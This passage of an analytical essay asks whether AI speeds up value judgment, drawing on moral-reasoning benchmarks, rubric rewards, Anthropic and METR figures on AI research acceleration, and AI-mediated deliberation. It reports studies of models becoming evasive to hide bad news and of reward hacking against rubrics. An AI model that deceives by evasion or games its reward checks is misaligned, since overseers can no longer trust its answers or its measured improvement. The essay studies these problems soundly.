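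He and colleagues found a similar change outside the games when they tested the model in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, outright lies fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, but evasive or incomplete answers rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed, but a test that counted only outright lies would have shown a large improvement in honesty.

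This is close to Christiano's example of Bob and Alice. A verifier can reward a model for getting other players to vote its way, but it doesn't show whether they were right to. The experiment does show that training can use checkable feedback on open-ended conversation, so AI could quickly learn skills beyond mathematics and code. Those skills probably include negotiating a settlement with the villagers, but not deciding what settlement would be fair.

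### Mathematics scores and moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) comes much closer to value judgment. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some for an AI adviser and some for an AI acting on its own. In one, a user asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

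The benchmark scores answers against lists of points that good reasoning should include or avoid, rather than against correct answers. The lists were written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and a second expert reviewed each one. Every dilemma has at least 20 points, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An AI model, GPT-oss-120b, then checked which points an answer met. Its results matched human experts' judgments fairly well, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that accounts for both false positives and false negatives) of about 76 out of 100 in its worst category.

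The benchmark's developers tested 14 models from 2025 and compared their scores with those on four other tests, of mathematics; programming; general knowledge and reasoning; and how much users like a model's answers. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The developers concluded that ability in mathematics and code doesn't predict moral reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done very well in mathematics and programming competitions, but met only 27% of the criteria on weighing moral considerations against each other, compared with an average of 48%.

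If the finding is right, it supports the capability version, because developers could greatly improve a model's mathematics without improving its moral reasoning. But there are several reasons to doubt the finding.

- With only 14 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 to stand out from chance. A moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.
- The main results score the models' working rather than their final answers, and for some commercial models only a summary of the working was available. Scores for the two had a correlation of just 0.21, or 0.47 after an adjustment for length. A person who asks for advice mostly reads the answer.
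- Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same developer. The developers of *MoReBench* suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The test would then partly measure how much a model writes.

Comparing finished models also can't show what caused the differences between them. Companies train their models on different data and with different rewards, and a company that works hard on mathematics may also work hard on avoiding legal trouble. The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, meeting 81% of the criteria on average. Developers have put a lot of effort into this, which suggests that training improves specific aspects of moral behaviour when developers target them.

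### What fine-tuning does to values

Training copies of one model in two different ways avoids that problem. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model they had further trained on 3,000 texts about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of helpful answers to general requests and another on 5,000 programming examples. An AI judge scored all three models on 30 English questions involving animals. The starting model scored 60.2%, the helpfulness model 35.7% and the programming model 65.2%. The programming model's score was not significantly different from the starting model's.

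In one question, a farmer asks how to manage several hundred wild horses that are damaging his land. The helpfulness model's answer recommended culling and fences, gave a price per head, and scored 0%. The programming model's answer also listed culling first, but it mentioned ethical concerns and alternatives such as fertility control, and it scored 100%.

This result seems to suggest that technical training leaves moral reasoning intact, but it doesn't test training with verifiers, because both copies learned by imitating examples. A further comparison used reinforcement learning, but reward models rather than verifiers supplied the scores, even for programming. Both models in that comparison ended up well below the starting model, at 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after programming training. Each subject also had a different reward model, so the subject may not explain the difference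 between them.

The helpfulness model may have become worse at everything. Two of the 20 answers the researchers inspected were garbled, and the model's score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22%. Its training data had known errors, such as truncated instructions.

The results for broader moral reasoning are even less certain. On 67 English questions about morally uncertain situations, the programming model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 percentage points. But when Seawell and colleagues ran the same questions together with Malay and Hindi versions, the English difference was only 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the larger one is weak evidence that learning to program improves moral reasoning.

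Even the clearer result on animals depends on what counts as an improvement. The organisation behind the study also helped create the animal test, and a high score means that a model shows the concern for animals the organisation wanted. Someone who sees wild horses as pests might prefer the answer that scored 0%. The experiment can therefore show that training moved a model away from particular values, but not whether its judgment got worse.

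### Rewarding answers that meet a rubric

Developers could train directly on rubrics like the ones that *MoReBench* uses for testing. Once a judge model has marked each criterion, the simplest reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a verifier is just a rubric with one criterion. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with several versions of their method. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights. Compared with training on marks from a judge that had no rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on a set of medical conversations and by up to 7% on hard multiple-choice science questions. The science questions have right answers, so the gain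 there means the model had learned more than how to satisfy a rubric.

A separate comparison tested models trained with different sources of rubrics on 1,000 medical conversations. Training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, while training on marks from a judge without a rubric gave 23.9%. Rubrics written by an AI model gave 35.9% if that model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it hadn't. Once people have supplied good answers, they may not need to write the criteria as well, which would make rubrics much less work to produce in medicine. For the compensation fund, someone would still have to decide which answers were good enough to use as references.

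More recent work combines rubrics with verifiers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses an ordinary program to check some rubric criteria, such as whether an answer gives the correct time, and a language model to judge only the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a mixture of verifier and rubric rewards worked better than either alone. It also describes another in which expert-written rubrics helped models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters follow complex instructions better. Rubrics therefore seem useful well beyond the small models used in most of these experiments.

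The main weakness is that a model can meet the criteria without giving a better answer, as in the medical experiment described earlier. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reported that experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that training mostly improved completeness, while accuracy, relevance and conciseness declined. The criteria mainly rewarded mentioning things, so the model mentioned more things. When judges gave credit wrongly, it was often because a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. A stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but they were of the same kinds.

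A model seems especially likely to learn to pass checks without improving its judgment when the task is moral reasoning. For example, it could learn to mention tenants, graveyards and future generations in every answer about a dam without getting any better at weighing them against each other.

### Whether a rubric provides feedback on values

Suppose a rubric for advice to the compensation fund gives 2 points for noticing the tenants who farmed land they didn't own, 1 for admitting that land prices are uncertain, and 3 for putting the poorest families first. A careful plan that favours the poorest earns all 6 points, for a reward of 1. An equally careful plan that favours the families who lost the most land earns 3 points, for a reward of 0.5. If the last criterion instead put the families with the largest losses of land first, the two rewards would swap. Training would run just as smoothly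 with either rubric, and no one could tell from the scores which rubric was right.

Here the author has clearly fixed the values in advance. It is less clear what happens if the rubric contains only criteria about the reasoning, such as explaining what each group would lose. *MoReBench* tested whether its rubrics favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for one choice and another group wrote one for the opposite choice. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference.

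That is good evidence against a large bias on average, though a sample of 30 could miss a small one, and biases in opposite directions would cancel out. It also shows that experts can agree on some features of good moral reasoning even when they disagree about the conclusion. A model could learn these features from feedback, which would make it less likely to overlook the tenants when giving advice.

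But even a rubric about reasoning has to specify which considerations matter. A philosopher who thinks that animals have no moral standing wouldn't deduct points from an answer for ignoring the wild horses. The experts behind *MoReBench* agreed well when they independently graded whether answers met the criteria, but they weren't grading whether the criteria were good. More than four fifths of them came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and villagers who believe that the dead have a claim on their graveyard might have written different criteria.

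Using AI to write the rubric doesn't avoid this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several leading models propose criteria, and another step merges them into one list. The list could include criteria that a single author would forget, but if the models share an assumption about what matters, the list will probably contain it without anyone having chosen it deliberately.

Rubrics could still speed up deliberation. People can read a rubric, object to a line in it and change how much each line counts, which they can't do with a reward model, whose standards are spread across billions of numbers. If the villagers spent two months agreeing on a rubric, an AI system could apply it to thousands of claims in an afternoon. They would have made the value judgment at human speed, but only once. This works best when the claims resemble the ones the villagers had in mind. If nobody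 foresaw a family's situation, the system will still produce a score, and someone has to notice that it doesn't mean much.

### What benchmark scores can show about capability

The capability version is about which competence comes first, and comparing percentages on two benchmarks can't show that. If a small model solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems and a larger one meets 48% of a moral reasoning rubric, the small model isn't necessarily better at mathematics than the larger one is at moral reasoning. The experts' best arguments for *MoReBench*, at about 500 words each, scored only a little over half of the maximum. A model that earns half the points may be reasoning about as well as the experts did, or it may have earned a different half by writing ten times as much.

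With a human baseline for each test, researchers could follow successive models and record when they first matched good human performance in mathematics and in moral reasoning. For moral reasoning, this would show when models reached the standard of the people who wrote the rubric. If rubrics written by people with opposing moral views gave similar dates, the result would depend less on whose values the test reflected.

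Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients when it considered a dilemma about using AI in mental health care, a mistake almost anyone would recognise. Enough mistakes like that would show that a model isn't ready to advise on such questions, but a model that made none could still recommend the wrong thing.

A more direct experiment would train one model with a verifier and have people with different moral views compare its moral advice from successive stages of training, without knowing which stage each answer came from. Yin and colleagues did this kind of training but measured conversation, and He and colleagues added a test of honesty. If moral advice stopped improving as early as conversation did, that would be good evidence for the capability version, at least for models trained this way.

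## Measured speed-ups in engineering and research

Training experiments show what a model learns, but measuring whether AI helps people finish work sooner requires studying people who use it in their jobs. AI companies have published some of the most detailed figures, drawn from their own staff. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is especially useful because it includes tests of both execution and research judgment on the same series of models.

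### A fixed goal and an open-ended one

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

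The figure of 52 measures how much faster the code runs, so it isn't an acceleration factor. An acceleration factor would compare the researcher's four to eight hours with the time Mythos Preview needs to reach the same result. Anthropic also warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a sloppier starting program would have produced a bigger number. But within eleven months, Claude models went from doing slightly worse on this test than a skilled person given four to eight hours to doing far better.

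This task suits AI about as well as any task could because nobody has to decide what counts as an improvement. Faster attempts rank higher, and the checks reject broken code.

Anthropic tested research judgment using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had pursued a direction that sent the session off course, showed various models only the work up to that moment, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, Opus 4.6 won 55%, Opus 4.7 won 59%, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

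The 17-fold rise on the first test isn't directly comparable to the 13-point rise on the second, because a win rate can't go above 100% and running speed has no such limit. Comparing each result with human performance is safer, but the 129 moments require some care.

The models' suggestions beat the researchers' decisions 51% of the time, but Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a bad decision, so the result doesn't show that the models match Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like. When it ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

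The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. If researchers choose badly at a proportion *w* of their decisions, then

overall win rate = 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

If a quarter of decisions are bad, the model wins 31% of comparisons. It would win half only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. These figures probably understate the model's ability slightly, because a suggestion as good as a strong human move may not count as a win. Even so, a researcher who always followed the model's advice would probably do worse than one who used it only when she was stuck.

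Another weakness is that the judge, a copy of Claude, may be biased towards the way other Claude models think. The 20% result shows that it doesn't favour them automatically, but a smaller bias could remain. The judge also had evidence only of what happened after the researcher's choice. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to guess how it would have turned out.

The sample is also small. If the two groups of 129 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 51% to 64% would run from about 1 to 25 percentage points. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller, because the models were tested on the same moments and scores rose steadily across four of the models.

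Finally, Anthropic sells the product it is testing. By November it was preparing what could be the largest public stock offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors would like to hear that Claude is learning to do research. To its credit, Anthropic published the less flattering 20% result, but outsiders can't rerun the test on private sessions. It is reasonable to believe that the models improved at this kind of decision, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

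### Research on problems that people chose

Anthropic's report also describes a project in which AI agents did research from start to finish. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The score was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap.

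Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents spent about ten times as long, so the comparison doesn't measure the speed-up at equal effort or equal quality. But agents can work in parallel, and $22.50 an hour is cheap for research.

The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which takes some research judgment. But they could see from a score how well each idea had worked, which is clearer feedback than most researchers get. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a method that nearly closed the gap in the experiment may be much less useful in practice.

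Agents have done worse without such a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another company's model did similarly on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on work that departs from their own approach. Still, the agents could evidently carry out the research without producing results that experts on the question would accept.

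METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found a similar contrast in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

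A researcher designing a useful evaluation has to work out what nobody yet knows about AI systems and which of it is worth finding out. A program can check whether the evaluation runs, but not whether anyone needs it. METR's staff are demanding and have particular needs, so other researchers might have found some use for the designs.

Feedback seems to matter in other sciences too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics. One of its examples is laboratory analysis. Given a contract lab's raw files and a two-sentence prompt, Claude Opus 5 returned finished results in 23 minutes for one type of data and 19 for another. It put the purity of a compound at 96.4%, while the lab had found 96.33%. The lab's analysis provided results to check against, and chemists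 had already decided which compound to make.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%.

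When Claude "leads", someone else has still written the prompt. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem for itself, work out what to do about it, and then build, test and deploy the solution, and that Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. The rise to 26% could therefore have happened without Claude getting any better at choosing problems, although completing a long task from a short prompt does involve many smaller decisions about what to try next.

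The index also doesn't show how much faster the research went. If it measured shares of working time, and the 26% that Claude leads now took no time, the research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from the work on which Claude only assists. Anthropic calls the index a prototype. The company relied on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. The result may depend a lot on how Anthropic divided up the work. Epoch AI has made its own list of more than sixty AI research tasks, which it describes as a first attempt that may have missed some.

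Anthropic also published a figure that is closer to a value judgment than the index is. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The right share depends partly on facts about what the computing would achieve, but also on how much risk a company may impose on other people for the sake of faster progress. Even an index of 100% would not show whether anyone had thought about this question more carefully than before.

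### From more code to more finished work

Gains for one engineer don't automatically become gains for the company. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

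In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. By October, users of its most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the later answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal polls.

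Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools are now long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but people may still be just as bad at estimating their own speed.

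Controlled trials have since become harder to run. When METR (2026) tried a newer version of its trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably a lower bound.

Even an accurate measure of speed may not show how much a company gained. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about "value", which it defined as what workers, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. The two can differ because people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says this work wouldn't otherwise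 have happened, so the fixes didn't save anyone four years of work. The gain was the reduction in errors, which could be worth much more or much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

(Value in this sense is not value judgment. A worker can report that AI helped her produce what her manager wanted without anyone considering whether the manager should have wanted it.)

The best available estimate for a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic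 was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae, METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use, also with much uncertainty.

These results are hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

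Outside Anthropic, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) compared coding activity with the software it produced. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't increase to match.

| What people counted | Size relative to before, or to work without AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported productivity at Anthropic, October 2026 | About 12 times | The Indian Express |
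| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Self-reported output at Anthropic, March 2026 | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Coding activity | Up to 2.8 times | Demirer and colleagues |
| Growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times | thezvi, quoting METR |
| Software releases | 1.3 times | Demirer and colleagues |

The rows cover different people and periods, so comparisons between them are approximate. But the gains are clearly smaller for measures closer to what an organisation finishes than for measures of how much faster individuals feel or how much they type.

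This is probably partly because some steps don't speed up. Suppose Anthropic's staff really did work 12 times faster wherever AI helped, but the company as a whole moved only twice as fast. The formula for the human-time remainder then implies that about 45% of the original work had no speed-up. In AI research, some of that time would be spent waiting for computers to finish experiments rather than for people. The staff may also have overestimated their gains, or spent them on tasks that mattered less.

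Anthropic has identified code review as one bottleneck. Before new code goes into use, another engineer usually checks it for mistakes. If an engineer used to spend five hours a week on this and the amount of code grew eightfold, she would need 40 hours a week to read it all as carefully as before. She could instead skim, let the code wait, or get help from AI. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. The company tested it on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is a useful gain, especially since human engineers had missed those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

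The same thing has happened in computer security, where AI now finds software flaws faster than people can patch them.

Code review checks whether code does its job, so a review backlog doesn't show that value judgment is slow. Anthropic describes a second bottleneck, closer to value judgment, in which its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so people have to choose among them. Much of that choice is research judgment, but a team deciding what to build next quarter may also be deciding whose problems to solve, and a large number of downloads wouldn't prove that it chose the right ones.

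### Whether research judgment is catching up

Anthropic offers two readings of its evidence. In the more cautious reading, AI never becomes good at choosing research directions but still speeds up research, because people spend their time on direction while Claude does the rest. In the other, AI lacks research judgment for a while and then acquires it. Anthropic compares this to explaining jokes, solving linguistic riddles and understanding what other people believe, all of which language models once did badly.

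The rise from 51% to 64% supports the second reading. So does Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. That rate rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, although a Claude judge decided what counted as success and an engineer still set the task. The opposing evidence is the 20% win rate against strong human moves, the two rejected results, and METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful.

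The two sets of evidence are compatible, because the first shows improvement and the second shows that the level is still low. Repeating the test on the 127 strong moves with each new model would help show whether AI is catching up with good researchers. If the win rate stayed near 20% while the score on bad decisions kept rising, the models would be getting better at correcting researchers' mistakes without getting closer to replacing them.

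There is also reason to expect progress apart from these small samples, because developers can collect past research decisions along with their results and train models on them. In software, they can do better by running both the researcher's next step and the model's and comparing the results, which is often practical for small experiments. This would turn many research decisions into tasks with checkable feedback. It would work much less well for choices that take months and a large share of the company's computers to test, and those may be the ones that matter most.

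If research judgment doesn't catch up, each researcher will have more projects to direct in the same working hours. On Anthropic's cautious reading, research will therefore get faster, but each piece of it may also get less thought.

### What this shows about values

Almost none of these measurements concerns value judgment. The tests start after someone has decided that faster code or a better-supervised model is worth having, and most of the workplace figures count what people produced, regardless of whether they should have produced it. The throughput version of the claim also needs a figure for how much the time people take to reach a considered view about what to build has changed, and neither Anthropic nor METR provides that figure. The evidence supports a large gain in execution and a smaller one in finished work, but it doesn't show whether value judgment has become faster or slower.

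An improvement in research judgment wouldn't fill the gap in evidence about value judgment. Anthropic could set up its test because people agree that a training run shouldn't crash. It would be harder to repeat the test with a committee that distributes money to families displaced by a dam, because people would disagree about when the committee took a wrong turn. Someone who thinks the poorest families should come first might choose the meeting at which the committee decided to pay by area of land, while someone who thinks people should get back what they lost might see that decision as correct. A judge who knew how everything turned out would still have to choose between these views.

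Better research judgment might still help with values indirectly, because a model that learns to detect when a researcher has ignored an alternative or trusted a bad result may also detect when a committee has done so. AI's ability to explain jokes also suggests that it can learn things a program can't mark. But people mostly agree on whether an explanation of a joke is right, and they agree less about value judgments.

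The closest thing to a direct measurement of value judgment is another task in METR's November update, which asked models to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance. This matters for the plans that Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog describe, because both require telling good philosophical reasoning from bad and would eventually rely on AI systems to help. On this evidence, people shouldn't leave the scoring to AI yet. Scoring arguments is also only part of value judgment, since a philosopher can recognise an excellent argument for a conclusion she rejects. And a single round of testing can't show whether models are improving at the task, or how fast.

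## Experiments with AI-assisted deliberation and moral advice

An AI system that is bad at scoring philosophical arguments might still help people reach their own judgments sooner. To show that it had, a study would have to establish three things:

1. People took less time, counting the hours of everyone involved.
2. Their judgment was at least as good as the one they would have reached without AI.
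3. They still endorsed it months later, after living with the results.

Any one of these is easy to achieve without the others. A committee can decide quickly by tossing a coin, and it may stay happy with its decision for years if it never hears from the people it harms. The second condition is the hardest to check, but researchers can look for signs of quality, such as whether people know the relevant facts, have considered everyone affected and can state the case against their own view.

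### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that mediates between people who disagree, in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

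The participants worked in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. A language model then drafted many group statements meant to express what the members had in common. A second model, a reward model like those used in RLHF, predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and voted again on versions that the system had revised in response.

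Because the reward model predicts each member's ranking separately, the system can avoid a statement that would please four people and infuriate the fifth.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries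 or better at including the minority's view.

Agreement within the groups also increased. The researchers measured it by subtracting the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Using the machine raised the average by about eight points. One person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the increase is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. Agreement didn't increase when other groups read and rated each other's opinions instead.

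However, the procedure may matter more than the AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Private mediation might therefore bring people together whether a human or an AI does it. If so, the AI's main contribution is to make mediation cheaper and faster.

The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But discussing one question with the machine still took about 15 minutes, and participants spent most of that time writing, reading and voting. If a human mediator had needed five minutes for each of the two rounds of drafting, the same discussion would have taken 25 minutes, so the machine would have made it only about 1.7 times as fast.

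Cutting the participants' role would probably make the result worse. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. That might have been only because they had put effort into criticising the original, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions used the criticisms and others ignored them. Participants still ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

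The experiment provides good evidence that the machine speeds up drafting, but much less evidence that it improves judgment. The machine doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group believes something false about the health service, the group statement may well repeat it. Participants also gave their final opinions in the same session, before they had time to reconsider.

### From five people to a thousand

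The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement increased by a similar amount, and on some questions many groups moved in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions about Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements caused the shifts.

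Tessler and colleagues called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it left out the stages in which a real assembly gathers facts and questions experts. Comparing its three hours with the weekends or months a real assembly takes would therefore greatly exaggerate the time saved.

Many of the same researchers later considered what would have to change before governments could use such a system. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. If each stage took 15 minutes, the residents could have a joint statement in 45 minutes. On the same assumptions, a million people would need six stages, or an hour and a half.

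This would be far faster, but minority concerns could easily disappear. Suppose only one table mentions tenant farmers, and each stage has an 80% chance of keeping the point. The point then has a 51% chance of surviving three stages and a 26% chance of surviving six. An advantage of the plan is that residents could check the statements from earlier stages for what was lost, but reading them takes time.

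Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that large groups might produce bland statements that everyone can accept because they have little content. It would also be hard to notice if the machine had attributed to the group an opinion that nobody held. The original experiments used groups of up to five people, and the researchers say the plan for larger groups still needs testing in real settings.

*Habermolt* (2026) finds that AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions far more efficiently than a person could, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. The paper concludes that AI "accelerates the mediator" without reducing the demands on participants. It therefore explores delegating the deliberation to AI representatives, which would save much more time. But an agreement between representatives would pass the test only if the people they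 represent also endorsed it, and people who hadn't followed the discussion might have little idea what they were endorsing.

### Whether agreement is the right aim

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics' arguments that the Habermas Machine aims at the wrong thing. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted people to structure discussions around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting method builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

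The managers of a dam's compensation fund could easily run into Volpe's problem. Everyone might endorse the statement that "all affected families deserve fair and timely support", but that statement doesn't help the managers decide whether poverty should count for more than lost land. If they treated its high approval rating as a decision, they would have skipped deliberating about that question.

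Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can accurately describe a disagreement instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a good answer if the statement is a starting point for a decision, but the approval ratings can't show whether a statement describes a disagreement usefully or hides it behind vague wording.

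Palomo Hernández's point also applies to the system's details. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%. Some people would see the increase as a welcome protection for minorities, and others as a departure from equal treatment. An earlier version of the system let its designers choose between counting everyone's preferences equally and considering only the least satisfied member. That choice is a value judgment, and the participants in a discussion might reasonably want to make it themselves.

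### How people rate moral advice from AI

Other experiments examine advice to individuals. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by people. But these people were university students, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the model's writing style explains its high ratings.

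*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a much stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

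A rater who calls an answer "correct" may only mean that she agrees with it, so these ratings may not measure the quality of the advice. Appiah might give worse advice than GPT-4o, or he might more often tell people things they don't want to hear. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised caution about such studies because the column's questions are so difficult. If the ratings did measure quality, AI would already have greatly sped up moral advice, because a model can write in seconds what a columnist might spend hours on.

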